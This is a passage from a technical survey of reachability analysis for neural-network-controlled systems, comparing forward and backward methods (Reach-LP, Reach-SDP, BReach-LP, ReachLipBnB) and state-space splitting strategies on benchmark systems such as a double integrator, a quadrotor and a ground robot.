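The first line raises any output below u_min to u_min, and the second lowers any value above u_max to u_max. With limits of −1 and 1, an output of 3 gives v = 3 and u = 1, and an output of −3 gives v = −1 and u = −1. The subtractions and additions fit into the biases of the surrounding linear layers. The result is an ordinary feedforward network whose hidden layers can still use any activation function that CROWN can bound.

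The extra layers reproduce the limits exactly at each state, but CROWN must relax the two new ReLUs, which can loosen the bounds. Everett and colleagues give the ReLUs' lower lines slope 0, so that no control within the affine bounds exceeds the limits. For the second ReLU, slope 0 means that max(0, u_max − v) is at least 0, hence u ≤ u_max. With slope 1 the bound would be u ≤ v, and v can be larger than u_max. However, a flat line discards the control's dependence on the state, with the effect shown in the column for a = 0 above. If CROWN's bounds show that the network never reaches its limits anywhere in the box, both new neurons are always active and the extra layers do not reduce accuracy.

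Reach-LP handles bounded noise with the same sign rule. A disturbance on the plant adds a term dω, and the worst case uses the upper or lower limit of each entry of ω, depending on the sign of the matching entry of d. Sensor noise also changes the network's input, so CROWN has to bound the network over a slightly larger box. Everett and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on the quadrotor, with sensor errors of up to 0.001 and disturbances of up to 0.005 in each variable. The boxes stayed informative for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight. Reach-SDP, as Hu and colleagues published it, gives no guarantee under such noise.

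### The comparison with Reach-SDP

Reach-SDP also analyzes the network and the plant together, with a tighter relaxation of the network. For each direction d, it looks for the smallest number b such that d·x(t+1) ≤ b. Hu and colleagues form three quadratic expressions in a vector that contains the state, the neuron outputs and the number 1. The first is nonnegative for every state in the current set, the second is nonnegative whenever the neurons behave as ReLUs, and the third equals 2(d·x(t+1) − b). If their sum is never positive, then d·x(t+1) − b cannot be positive for any true state, so b is a valid bound. The solver adjusts b and the weights inside the first two expressions, and each direction requires its own semidefinite program.

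The expression for the neurons constrains pairs of neurons, and CROWN has no counterpart to these constraints. If one ReLU has a larger input than another, its output is at least as large, and the outputs differ by no more than the inputs do.

Everett and colleagues compared six analyses of the double integrator over five steps, all on the same desktop processor:

| Method | Runtime (s) | Error |
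|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis with CROWN | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Separate analysis with refined intervals | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 670.26 | 12 |

The clearest difference is between separate and joint analysis. Separate analysis with CROWN relaxes the network in the same way as Reach-LP, but Reach-LP's joint bound reduces the error by a factor of about 410 and takes no longer to compute. An extra factor of 3.3 in area at each of the five steps would compound to a difference of this size. The refined intervals come from a method that bounds the controls more tightly by repeatedly splitting the network's input, guided by simulation. It took about 50 times as long as Reach-LP and still had 44 times the error. As in the one-neuron example, tightening the range of the controls can't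 recover how they depend on the states.

The errors are ratios of areas, so they look larger than the errors in the boxes' widths. In two dimensions, an error of 1,590 means a box is about 40 times too wide in each direction, on average. The factor is about 14 for Reach-SDP and about 6 for Reach-LP with 16 cells.

Reach-LP is about 2,500 times faster than Reach-SDP (42.57/0.017), but its error is 7.7 times as large. The table's caption in the paper gives the speedup as 4,000, which does not match the table's numbers. In the ablation above, replacing the semidefinite programs with linear programs makes the computation about 186 times faster, and replacing the linear programs with the formula makes it a further 13 times faster.

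The paper's abstract claims a fivefold reduction in conservatism in 150 times less computation time, but this compares Reach-LP with 16 cells to Reach-SDP with one. With 16 cells each, Reach-LP is still about 2,500 times faster, but its error is 2.8 times as large. The uneven comparison is partly justified because users care about the accuracy they can get in a given time, and in the 670 seconds that Reach-SDP needs for 16 cells, Reach-LP could process about 40,000. The abstract credits linear relaxations and partitioning together, but the gain in accuracy over Reach-SDP comes from the partitioning, since the semidefinite relaxation is tighter when the cells are the same, as theory would suggest.

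How much tighter Reach-SDP is depends on the experiment. In the conference paper, which still used a linear-programming solver, Everett, Habibi and How measured an error of 848 for Reach-LP and 206 for Reach-SDP without splitting. With 16 cells, the errors were almost equal, at 19.87 and 19.35, and Reach-LP took 9.87 seconds while Reach-SDP took 347. The errors were probably close because small cells leave few unstable neurons, which makes the two relaxations nearly the same, and because most of the remaining error comes from storing sets as boxes, which both methods do. Reach-LP's error without splitting rose to 1,590 in the later version of the paper, possibly because the controller was retrained. The switch to a closed form can't explain the increase, since it returns the same sets.

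The conference paper also tested whether the sets could be used to prove that the system ends within 0.25 of the origin in both position and velocity after five steps, and that it stays out of a forbidden region. Reach-SDP proved this with and without splitting the initial set. Reach-LP failed on the whole set but succeeded when it was split into 16 cells, in half the time Reach-SDP took without splitting.

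The test favors Reach-LP in two ways. First, Everett and colleagues ran Reach-SDP from Python through cvxpy, and each of its 20 programs took about two seconds. The matrix in each program has only about 15 rows, which is small for a semidefinite solver, so a leaner implementation might be considerably faster. Second, the test used boxes, although Reach-SDP can use other shapes. On their own double integrator, Hu and colleagues used eight facets instead of a box's four and obtained sets that fitted closely over six steps. For the quadrotor they used ellipsoids, which a semidefinite program can shrink directly, with one program per step. They recommend ellipsoids for systems with many state variables, where good facet directions are hard to find. Reach-LP doesn't offer ellipsoids, because its sets are boxes or polytopes with facet directions chosen in advance.

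### Deeper networks and more state variables

Everett and colleagues trained controllers with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each to test how runtime depends on network depth. Reach-LP's runtime rose from 0.6 to 0.74 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800 seconds with ten layers. The matrix in Reach-SDP's semidefinite program has a row for every neuron, so it grows from about 15 rows with two hidden layers to 55 with ten. In Reach-LP, a deeper network only lengthens the CROWN pass, and the linear programs still have two variables each.

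The same runtimes of 0.6 to 0.74 seconds appear in the conference paper, which predates the closed form. They are far above the 0.017 seconds in the later table, so they include the solver's overhead and probably overstate how long Reach-LP takes today. They may also hide how much depth affects runtime. A test with wide layers would be more demanding than this one because CROWN's operation count grows with the cube of the layers' width. The test measured only runtime, not how the error grows with depth.

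Everett and colleagues tested the method on a standard model of a component of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables and three control inputs. Each step requires 540 limits, two per variable. An analysis took 25.34 seconds on average, which is fast for a system of this size. This speed is possible because the method computes separate limits for each variable, so neither the number of limits nor the work per limit grows exponentially with the number of variables.

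The result gives little information about accuracy, however, because Everett and colleagues plotted the sets for only two of the 270 variables and gave no error. The uniform grid that tightened the bounds on the double integrator is also impractical here, since cutting every variable's range in half would produce 2²⁷⁰ cells, or about 10⁸¹. Loose bounds on a system like this have to be improved another way.

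### Improvements since 2021

A later paper, *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), simplifies the derivation by treating the closed-loop bound as a direct corollary of CROWN. With the plant appended as a final linear layer, CROWN's backward pass chooses between upper and lower bounds by sign, just as Reach-LP does with dB. α-CROWN can then tune the slopes for the next state, as the one-neuron example needed at its third step. According to the same paper, one can also append the safety property as further layers and check it there, without computing the set explicitly.

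In *ReachLipBnB*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022) use a different network bound. They compute in advance a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change in chosen directions. During the analysis, they combine this constant with the output at one point to bound the output over a whole region almost instantly. The bound is conservative, so they split the region until the error falls below a chosen tolerance. They also take the facet directions from simulated trajectories so the facets line up with the true set. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) also changes the facet directions during the analysis.

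Interval methods now also use the joint principle. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses a tighter update for linear discrete-time plants. The update multiplies the lower and upper limits of the state by the positive and negative parts of closed-loop matrices. For a single matrix M, this is the closed form above in terms of endpoints, since the positive part of M times the upper limits plus the negative part times the lower limits equals Σₖ |εₖMₖ| + Mx̊.

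*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) combines such an update with adaptive splitting. On the double integrator, it reports a set of area 0.062, computed in 0.103 seconds, and claims better accuracy and runtime than ReachLipBnB and the split versions of Reach-LP. This area is not comparable with the errors in the table above, because it is an absolute area and the controller is a different network, with hidden layers of ten and five neurons. The comparison tests the update and the splitting scheme together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

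More recent speed gains come largely from hardware. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports a GPU implementation that was about 100 times faster than a CROWN baseline over ten steps, but its sets were slightly looser. A lightweight interval tool was a little faster in the same test, but up to 95% of its sets became infinitely large because of numerical overflow.

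None of these changes removes the looseness that builds up when each step starts from the previous step's box. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes one-step bounds as still common, and notes that bounding several steps together gives tighter sets but takes more computation.

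## Backprojection sets from forward analysis

Everett and colleagues avoided inverting the network by running CROWN forward on a box around the backreachable set. They used this to under-approximate backprojection sets for goals, and *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* adapted the construction to obstacles in a method called BReach-LP.

### Three steps to an over-approximation

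The first step ignores the network and uses only the control limits. The pairs of states and admissible controls that lead into the target form the set

F_R = {(x, u) : Ax + Bu + c ∈ X_T, u ∈ U, x ∈ X}.

If the target set, control limits and operating region are boxes or polytopes, all these constraints are linear. Minimizing and maximizing each state variable over F_R takes two linear programs per variable and gives a box R̄₋₁ around the backreachable set.

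In the second step, CROWN bounds the network over this box:

Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in R̄₋₁.

The third step repeats the first with these bounds in place of the control limits:

F_P = {(x, u) : Ax + Bu + c ∈ X_T, Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α, x ∈ R̄₋₁}.

Two more linear programs per variable find the smallest and largest value of each state variable in F_P. The box between these values, P̄₋₁, is the over-approximation. (The printed equations, both in the conference paper and in the later article by Rober and colleagues, attach the minimum to the upper limit and the maximum to the lower one. The pseudocode has them the right way round.)

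The box P̄₋₁ is sound if it contains every state x in the true backprojection set. For any such x, the control u = π(x) leads into the target, so the pair (x, u) lies in F_R, provided that the network respects the control limits and x lies in the operating region. Then x lies in R̄₋₁, where CROWN's bounds hold, so (x, u) also lies in F_P and x lies in P̄₋₁. The argument must place x in R̄₋₁ before using CROWN's bounds, because they can fail outside the box on which CROWN computed them.

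In the one-neuron example, let the target be [0.5, 1] and the control limits [−1, 1]. The current state equals the next state minus the control, so the backreachable set runs from 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to 1 + 1 = 2. Over [−0.5, 2], the chord above the ReLU is 0.8x + 0.4, and the next state lies between

0.6x − 0.2 and (1 − 0.5a)x,

where a is again the slope of the line below the ReLU. Part of this range falls in the target if its lower end is at most 1 and its upper end is at least 0.5. The first condition gives x ≤ 2. The second gives x ≥ 1 if a = 1, and x ≥ 0.5 if a = 0. The over-approximation is therefore [1, 2] with a = 1, which is exactly the true backprojection set, and [0.5, 2] with a = 0. CROWN's area rule picks a = 1 here.

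A simpler method would divide the backreachable box into cells, run a forward analysis on each, and keep every cell whose image touches the target. In the example, the single cell [−0.5, 2] maps to [−0.5, 1], which overlaps the target, so this method would keep the whole cell. The linear programs can discard part of a cell, and they reduce [−0.5, 2] to [1, 2] without splitting it.

### Why the linear programs remain

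Forward analysis of a box needs no solver, because the sign rule removes the control from the problem and leaves one linear function to maximize. That rule treats one direction at a time, but in backward analysis a single control has to bring every variable of the next state into the target at once. In the double integrator, the acceleration that brings the position into range may push the velocity out of range. Removing the control separately for each variable would still give a sound set, but a larger one, because it would allow one acceleration for the position and another for the velocity. BReach-LP instead keeps the control as a variable, so it needs a solver.

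The first step often has a closed-form solution. If A is invertible and the operating region contains the backreachable set, then x = A⁻¹(y − Bu − c), where y is the next state. Since y and u range independently over boxes, the same sum of absolute values as in the forward case gives the limits on x.

For the double integrator, take a target with positions from 2.5 to 3 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, and let the acceleration range from −1 to 1. The formula gives a box with positions from 1.75 to 3.75 and velocities from −1.25 to 1.25. The box has an area of 5, which is 20 times that of the target, and CROWN has to bound the network over all of it. The exact backreachable set is a slanted polygon with an area of only 1.75, so no admissible control reaches the target from most states in the box.

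### Dependence on the control limits

The limits U affect both accuracy and soundness. In the one-neuron example, widening them from [−1, 1] to [−3, 3] enlarges the backreachable set to [−2.5, 4]. The chord is looser over this longer interval, so the over-approximation grows from [1, 2] to about [1, 2.56], even with a = 1.

Limits that are too narrow do more harm. If an engineer enters [−0.25, 0.25] but the controller's output reaches −1, the first step returns [0.25, 1.25] and misses the states from 1.25 to 2, all of which enter the target. If the actuator does clip the control to this range, appending the two clipping layers from the forward analysis gives the network in the proof the same limits as the hardware.

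Akinwande and colleagues object that tight bounds on a controller's output are often hard to obtain. Their method for nonlinear plants does not need such bounds. It starts from the whole operating region and shrinks that region by repeating the analysis, an idea from earlier work on linear plants.

### Counting the linear programs

BReach-LP uses the box from one time step as the target for the next, and at each time step it can divide R̄₋₁ into r cells and bound each separately. The count of 2·n·r·τ linear programs, for n state variables and τ time steps, covers only the third step of the method. The first step, which comes before the splitting, adds 2n programs per time step, for a total of 2·n·(r + 1)·τ. With a single cell, the first step doubles the number of programs, from 20 to 40 for the double integrator over five time steps. With the quadrotor's 15,625 cells, it adds only 12 programs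 to 187,500.

After each time step, BReach-LP replaces the boxes from the separate cells with one box around them all, and the excess area becomes part of the next target. On the double integrator, Rober and colleagues measured an error of 24.5 at the last step, which means the box was on average about five times too wide in each direction. The analysis took 1.54 seconds. Variants that keep the constraints of several time steps together reduce this error considerably.

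### When every control must reach the target

To prove that a system reaches a goal, one needs the states from which every control between CROWN's bounds leads into the target. The first two steps stay the same. For the third, Everett and colleagues apply the sign rule of the forward analysis to each variable of the next state, which gives

Mᴸx + qᴸ ≤ x(t+1) ≤ Mᵁx + qᵁ.

Let the target be the box between the vectors s and S. The under-approximation is the polytope

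{x ∈ R̄₋₁ : Mᴸx + qᴸ ≥ s and Mᵁx + qᵁ ≤ S}.

For any current state in this polytope, the true next state lies between two bounds that are both inside the target, so the current state belongs to the backprojection set. The 4n inequalities describe the polytope directly, and a solver is useful only to check whether it is empty.

Treating the variables one at a time loses no accuracy here, because every control meets all the requirements exactly when, for each requirement, every control meets it. The equivalence fails for "some control", since different controls might meet different requirements, so *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* could not reuse the formula for obstacles and used linear programs instead.

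In the one-neuron example, the two inequalities are 0.6x − 0.2 ≥ 0.5 and (1 − 0.5a)x ≤ 1. The first holds when x ≥ 7/6. With a = 1, the second becomes x ≤ 2, so the under-approximation is [7/6, 2], which covers five sixths of the true set. With a = 0, the slope that made the over-approximation 1.5 times as long as the true set, the second becomes x ≤ 1, so no state satisfies both inequalities and the under-approximation is empty.

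Splitting the backreachable set fixes this. If the set is split at 0.75, the neuron is active throughout the right-hand cell, so the bounds there are exact and the under-approximation becomes [1, 2] with either slope.

Everett and colleagues tested the formula on the double integrator with the target used above. Their pseudocode splits the backreachable set, but in the experiment they split the target into grids from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 and computed one polytope for each target cell. On the coarsest grid, many polytopes were empty and the union had clear gaps, which finer grids largely filled. To check the polytopes, they sampled states from them and simulated one step. All the samples landed in the target.

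Splitting the target can exclude states from the under-approximation, because all the possible successors of a state must then fit into a single target cell. If the one-neuron target is cut at 0.75, the two pieces of the under-approximation are about [1.14, 1.5] and [1.55, 2]. The states between 1.5 and 1.55 are excluded because their possible successors lie on both sides of 0.75. The total length is slightly less than without splitting, whereas a single cut in the backreachable set gave the exact answer.

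The experiment covered only one time step, and repeating the construction is harder for a goal than for an obstacle. The formula takes a box as its target, but the first step produces a union of polytopes. A box around that union would include states with no guarantee of reaching the goal. A second step would have to start from boxes inside the union, and each repetition would discard more states. For nonlinear plants, Akinwande and colleagues search for such inner boxes and confirm each one with a forward analysis.

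### Earlier backward methods

Like the three-step method, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2020) avoids inverting the network. It computes exact backward sets for ReLU networks by moving through the input space one polyhedron at a time. On each polyhedron, the network is an affine function, Cx + d. If the target is the set of outputs y with Hy ≤ g, the inputs in that polyhedron that reach it are those satisfying H(Cx + d) ≤ g. These inequalities are linear in x, so C need not be invertible. The one-neuron example has two pieces. Negative states stay where they are and never reach [0.5, 1], while positive states halve, so the backward set is [1, 2].

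The algorithm can also stop as soon as it finds an unsafe polyhedron. Vincent and Schwager took 87 seconds on a laptop to compute forward and backward sets over 50 time steps for a network that models a pendulum.

The method applies only to ReLU networks, whereas BReach-LP accepts any activation function that CROWN can bound. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* raises a second objection, that the method analyzes a network that models the dynamics rather than one that controls a known plant. This matters less for linear plants, because a ReLU layer can pass the state through unchanged using x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), so a linear plant and its ReLU controller together form a single ReLU network. The more serious limit is the number of polyhedra, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and multiplies over time steps.

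In a study of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran (2022) instead round the state to a grid before it enters the network, which leaves a finite number of inputs to examine. Rober and colleagues acknowledge that this is fast, but object that the rounding alters the controller and can change its behaviour, and that the method does not handle continuous outputs such as an acceleration. The first objection does not apply if the engineers deploy the rounded controller, since the proof then covers the system that runs. The second limitation rules out using the method on most of the robots discussed here. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

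### A robot that can pass on either side

The clearest case for backward analysis is a ground robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. Rober (2023), in *BReach-LP*, warns that forward methods can be prohibitively conservative in such non-convex settings. In Rober and colleagues' experiment, the state is the robot's position in the plane and the control is its velocity, so A and B are identity matrices. The obstacle is the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1.

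The controller has two hidden layers of ten neurons and was trained on 100,000 samples of a vector field that flows around the obstacle from left to right. The field pushes the robot up if it is above the horizontal axis and down if it is below. On the axis, the forward speed falls to zero two units from the center and becomes negative closer in, so the field does not drive even a perfectly centered robot into the obstacle.

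When the robot starts in a square of side 1 centered at (−5, 1), every trajectory passes above the obstacle, and forward analysis with Reach-LP proves that the robot is safe. When the square is centered at (−5, 0) instead, some trajectories pass above the obstacle and others pass below it. The forward sets then cover the obstacle too, so the analysis, which takes 0.5 seconds, does not prove that the robot is safe.

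Splitting the starting square would help only if the cut followed the boundary where the network switches between up and down, which Rober and colleagues consider difficult in practice. The conference paper used a 4 × 4 grid for its forward sets, which puts a grid line on the axis where the training field switches, and the forward analysis still failed. This is probably because a ReLU network is continuous, so in a narrow strip around the learned boundary it outputs every sideways velocity between up and down. Any cell that contains part of the strip then spreads out as it moves forward.

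Rober and colleagues computed nine backprojection sets of the obstacle with HyBReach-LP, a multi-step variant, using 12 cells placed where they reduce the error most. All nine sets stayed close to the obstacle and none touched the starting square, which proves that the robot does not collide within nine seconds. The computation took 2.0 seconds, four times as long as the forward attempt. The backward sets are also single boxes, but a box is a reasonable shape here because the states that lead into the obstacle form one compact group around it.

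*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* had already certified the same scenario in 2.35 seconds, using one-step BReach-LP and a uniform 4 × 4 grid, so the proof does not depend on the refinements.

The same paper tests a controller with a deliberate fault. The controller was trained on data in which the robot steers toward the obstacle from states along a diagonal line. From the starting square at (−5, 1), which was safe with the original controller, the simulated robot hits the obstacle after six seconds. The fifth and sixth backprojection sets overlap the starting square, so the analysis does not certify the controller. The overlap alone could be a false alarm, but the simulation confirms the collision.

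Backward analysis can sometimes guarantee safety at every future time step. If P̄₋₁ lies entirely inside the obstacle, then every state that leads into the obstacle in one step is already inside it, so a robot that starts outside never enters as long as it stays within the operating region. Rober and colleagues prove a general form of this result and apply it to their quadrotor, where the first of the six backprojection sets is enough.

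### When to analyze forward

Forward analysis takes less computation per step than backward analysis. For a linear plant it has the closed-form solution, and it applies CROWN to the set of states the system can occupy rather than to a backreachable box that may be many times larger than the target. If all trajectories stay together, as they do from (−5, 1), forward analysis already gives the proof and backward analysis takes longer.

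A controller that steers toward a point pulls neighbouring states together, so some of the excess in a forward set shrinks at the next step, whereas the same excess grows going backward. For example, the one-neuron loop halves positive states, so an interval of positive states that is 0.1 too long has a preimage that is 0.2 too long.

Backward analysis also needs an operating region. An obstacle's position does not limit how fast a robot might approach it, and the backprojection set can include distant states with velocities the robot would never have at the start. Rober and colleagues therefore require the user to supply the set X of plausible states. In a forward analysis, the starting set already provides this information.

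Forward analysis is usually better for proving that a system reaches its goal, since a forward over-approximation that ends inside the goal completes the proof, while a backward under-approximation may be empty. The exception is a design problem in which the goal is known and the starting set is not. Everett and colleagues suggest choosing the direction according to which of the two sets is known and which changes often. One computation of the forward sets works for any number of obstacles, since the sets do not depend on them. Because backprojection sets do not depend on the starting set, an engineer can compute them once for a fixed obstacle and then check each new starting position almost instantly.

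The two directions can also share the work. Akinwande and colleagues run a forward analysis from the starting set for most of the horizon and a backward analysis from the target for the last few steps, and then compare the sets where they meet. They give at least three quarters of the steps to the forward part, because they expect a backward step to take more computation. Their tests concern nonlinear plants, where each bound requires a mixed-integer program:

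| System | Forward only (s) | Combined, obstacle (s) | Combined, goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with an actuator (TORA), 20 steps | 2.0 to 3.3 | 6.4 to 8.9 | 10.1 to 16.7 |
| Unicycle car, 50 steps | 1,158 to 2,928 | 260 to 409 | 261 to 385 |
| Aircraft attitude, 10 steps | 5,823 to 7,223 | 3,459 to 4,182 | 7,350 to 10,659 |

For the car, the combined analysis checks a single property up to 7.6 times faster than the forward analysis, but it needs separate runs for the obstacle and the goal, which one forward run checks together. When both runs are counted, the combined analysis is 2.2 to 3.7 times faster for the car, but takes about twice as long for the aircraft and 7.6 to 8.7 times as long for the cart. The ranges cover three controller sizes.

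## Splitting the state space into cells

CROWN's bounds loosen as the region grows, so cutting the region into cells and bounding the network on each one can recover accuracy. The combined result is sound because every state in the region belongs to some cell. But each cell requires another run of the bounding method, and a badly placed cut can double the computation without improving accuracy. Much of the research on splitting is therefore about where to cut.

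### What smaller cells gain

For a single ReLU, splitting a cell leaves one part without a kink and narrows the gap between the bounds on the other. For smooth activation functions such as tanh, the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the cell's width, so halving the width reduces the gap to about a quarter.

With several state variables, a first-layer neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A grid that divides each of n variables into k pieces has kⁿ cells, but one hyperplane crosses only on the order of kⁿ⁻¹ of them. The neuron is stable in all the other cells, so cutting them further can't improve its bounds. A uniform grid cuts them anyway, and with five pieces per variable it has almost 9.8 million cells in ten dimensions.

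In two dimensions, a uniform grid is still worth the extra computation. Everett and colleagues divide the initial set into a grid, follow each cell separately through all the time steps, and return the union of the results. On the double integrator, using sixteen cells instead of one took about 15 times as long and reduced the error by a factor of 47. The error falls this much partly because the cells stay separate over the whole horizon. Each of the sixteen analyses starts from a small box, so its bounds loosen less from step to step.

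### A cut in the wrong place

The backward one-neuron example shows how a cut can fail. The target is [0.5, 1], the backreachable set is [−0.5, 2], and the true backprojection set is [1, 2]. With slope a = 0 for the line below the ReLU, BReach-LP returned [0.5, 2].

Halving the backreachable set at 0.75 gives two cells. In the right-hand cell the neuron is always active, so the bounds are exact and only the states in [1, 2] remain. In the left-hand cell the upper bound on the next state is still x, so the bounds don't rule out that the states from 0.5 to 0.75 reach the target. The smallest box around [0.5, 0.75] and [1, 2] is [0.5, 2], the same as before the split, and computing it takes twice the work.

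Cutting at 0 instead makes the bounds exact in both cells. No state below 0 reaches the target, and the bound for the cell above 0 is [1, 2].

The cut at 0.75 was enough for the under-approximation in the previous section because a cell with loose bounds adds no states there, and the exact cell supplies the whole answer. In an over-approximation, a cell with loose bounds adds states that don't belong, and a single such cell at the edge can make the box too large.

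### Forward splitting guided by simulation

In a network with several layers, the useful places to cut are hard to read off the weights. Everett and colleagues look for them by simulation, with a greedy algorithm adapted from earlier work on networks outside a feedback loop. It simulates random initial states and draws a box around the samples at each time step. Then it bounds the whole initial set, puts it on a list as the first cell, and repeats these steps:

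1. Take the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond the samples' box at the last time step.
2. If the cell's computed sets lie inside the samples' boxes at every time step, set the cell aside. Any valid box has to contain the samples, so tightening this cell cannot shrink the overall box.
3. Otherwise, cut the cell in half, bound both halves over the whole horizon, and put them on the list.

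With a = 0 again, the computed set after one forward step of the one-neuron loop from [−1, 2] is also [−1, 2], while the samples fill roughly [−1, 1]. Splitting the starting interval at 0.5 gives the images [−1, 0.5] and [0.25, 1], whose union, [−1, 1], is the exact reachable set.

The list rarely empties, because random samples almost never include the most extreme states. The box around the samples is therefore slightly too small, and a cell that reaches the true boundary always extends past it, so the user has to limit the runtime or the number of cuts. The algorithm bounds every cell that it later cuts, so ending with r cells takes 2r − 1 runs of the bounding method, compared with r for a grid. It matches a grid's number of runs when it ends with about half as many cells.

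### Backward splitting guided by simulation

For backward analysis, Rober and colleagues sample the backreachable box, simulate the samples forward, and draw a box Q around those that reach the target. Any box that contains the backprojection set also contains Q, so splitting the region inside Q cannot tighten the outer box, even if the network's bounds are loose there.

The algorithm starts with the whole backreachable box as one cell and always cuts the cell furthest from Q. If the cell contains samples that reach the target, the cut leaves all of them on the same side. If it contains none, the algorithm cuts it in half. It then checks whether each new cell contains any state that satisfies the linear constraints. A cell with no such state cannot lead into the target, so the algorithm never cuts it again. It also doesn't cut cells below a minimum volume. It stops when it reaches the maximum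 number of cells, or when the furthest cell is one that it may not cut.

In the one-neuron example, Q is approximately [1, 2], so the first cut falls near 1. The algorithm then takes the cell furthest from Q, [−0.5, 1], which contains no samples that reach the target, and halves it at 0.25. States below 0.25 cannot reach the target even under the loose bound, so the algorithm discards that cell. The neuron is active throughout [0.25, 1], so the bounds there are exact and leave only the state 1. The two cuts give [1, 2], although neither falls on the kink at 0.

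The samples affect only where the cuts are made. Poor samples waste cells but do not make the result unsound, because the cells still cover the whole backreachable box. Samples can be poor when there are many state variables, because the backprojection set can occupy so little of the box that few random states land in it.

Rober and colleagues compared guided splitting with a uniform grid on the double integrator over five steps. They used a 100 × 100 grid as a reference for the lowest error that this kind of splitting can reach. Guided splitting reached that error in about 2 seconds, while a 12 × 12 uniform grid took 5 seconds and still had a higher error. Their plots show that the uniform grid is less efficient because many of its cells lie in parts of the backreachable box far from the true set, and others lie in the middle, where no cut can change the enclosing box.

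### Branch and bound with a Lipschitz constant

CROWN has to run again on every new cell. Entesari and colleagues avoid this in ReachLipBnB with their Lipschitz bound, which is looser but almost free. If the quantity of interest, such as the next position, has the Lipschitz constant L, then over a box it stays within

(value at the center) ± L · (half the box's diagonal).

The method computes L by solving one semidefinite program for each direction at each time step. A constant that holds on a region also holds on every part of it, so the method reuses L for all the cells. Bounding a new cell takes one evaluation of the network, at the cell's center.

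In the one-neuron loop, the next state never changes faster than the current state, so L = 1. On [−1, 2], the center 0.5 moves to 0.25, and the bound on the largest next state is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, while the true maximum is 1. Cutting at 0.5 gives a bound of 0.5 for the left-hand cell and 1.375 for the right-hand one. The center of the right-hand cell moves to 0.625, which exceeds the left-hand cell's bound, so the method discards the left-hand cell. Cutting the right-hand cell once more lowers the bound to 1.1875.

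Reusing the constant also makes the bound in this example looser than necessary. The loop's slope on the right-hand cell is only 0.5, and using L = 0.5 there would have given the exact maximum after the first cut.

The full algorithm repeats this separately for each upper and lower limit. In each round, it takes up to 512 cells with the most extreme bounds, cuts each across its longest edge, and discards the cells that cannot contain the extreme value. It stops when the bound is within a chosen tolerance of a value that some state attains. The other splitting methods described here stop when they reach a budget and do not guarantee any accuracy in advance. But the tolerance applies to one step from the stored box, so errors from earlier boxes still accumulate.

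Entesari and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator over five steps, with a controller whose hidden layers have ten and five neurons:

| Tolerance | Runtime (s) | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 1.204 | 4,300 |
| 0.001 | 1.518 | 8,800 |

Going from the loosest tolerance to the tightest added 7,700 branches and about half a second of runtime, or 0.07 milliseconds per branch. Each linear program that Everett and colleagues solved took about a hundred times as long as one branch. Most of the remaining runtime probably goes to solving the 20 semidefinite programs for the constants.

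On the same problem, Reach-LP with greedy splitting took 0.89 seconds and Reach-SDP took 2.01. Entesari and colleagues report no errors for these two methods in their table, so it compares them only on speed. Everett and colleagues measured 42.57 seconds for Reach-SDP on a smaller controller. The shorter time here supports the suspicion that much of their figure was overhead.

Entesari and colleagues also tried checking four sub-cells before cutting a cell, which reduced the number of branches at the tightest tolerance from 8,800 to 5,200 but raised the runtime to 2.384 seconds. Their second change, training the controller to have a smaller Lipschitz constant, worked better, with 2,900 branches and a runtime of 1.226 seconds. Engineers can use it only if they can still retrain the network.

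The number of cells the method may need still grows with the dimension of the state space. A cell is guaranteed to be accurate enough once its diagonal is at most twice the tolerance divided by L. With L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, splitting an entire unit square that finely would take about 500,000 cells. In the experiment, discarding cells kept the count to about 440 branches per limit. Entesari and colleagues describe the approach as one for systems with few inputs. They applied it to a quadrotor with six state variables, but the initial box was at most 0.1 wide in any variable and so needed little splitting.

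### Fewer and faster linear programs

Backward analysis still requires solving two linear programs per state variable in each cell. Rober and colleagues found two ways to reduce the time this takes without changing the resulting set.

SkipLP omits programs that cannot affect the answer. The analysis builds its box cell by cell, and a cell can extend the box in a given direction only if the cell reaches past the box in that direction. In the one-neuron example with the cut at 0.75, the left-hand cell gives [0.5, 0.75]. The right-hand cell begins at 0.75, so minimizing over it cannot give a value below 0.5, and the analysis can skip that program. It solves three programs instead of four and still returns [0.5, 2].

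The computation saved depends on the order in which the cells are processed. If the first few happen to reach the edges of the final box, the analysis can skip almost everything in the middle.

The other speedup reduces the time cvxpy spends translating each program into the solver's standard form, which can take longer than solving programs this small. The programs for different cells differ only in the limits of the cell and in CROWN's Φ, Ψ, α and β. In disciplined parametric programming, the user declares these numbers as parameters, and cvxpy translates the program once and fills in new numbers for each cell. This works only if the program follows certain rules, one of which forbids multiplying two parameters together. The constraint Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α complies because each parameter either stands alone or multiplies a variable.

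On the double integrator, the two savings together reduced the runtime of the one-step BReach-LP from 1.540 to 0.855 seconds and that of the multi-step HyBReach-LP from 2.243 to 0.838 seconds. The multi-step method had taken about 46% longer than the one-step method, but with both savings the two took about the same time.

### The quadrotor ablation

Rober and colleagues measured the contribution of each technique on a linearized quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The task was to prove that the quadrotor avoids an obstacle:

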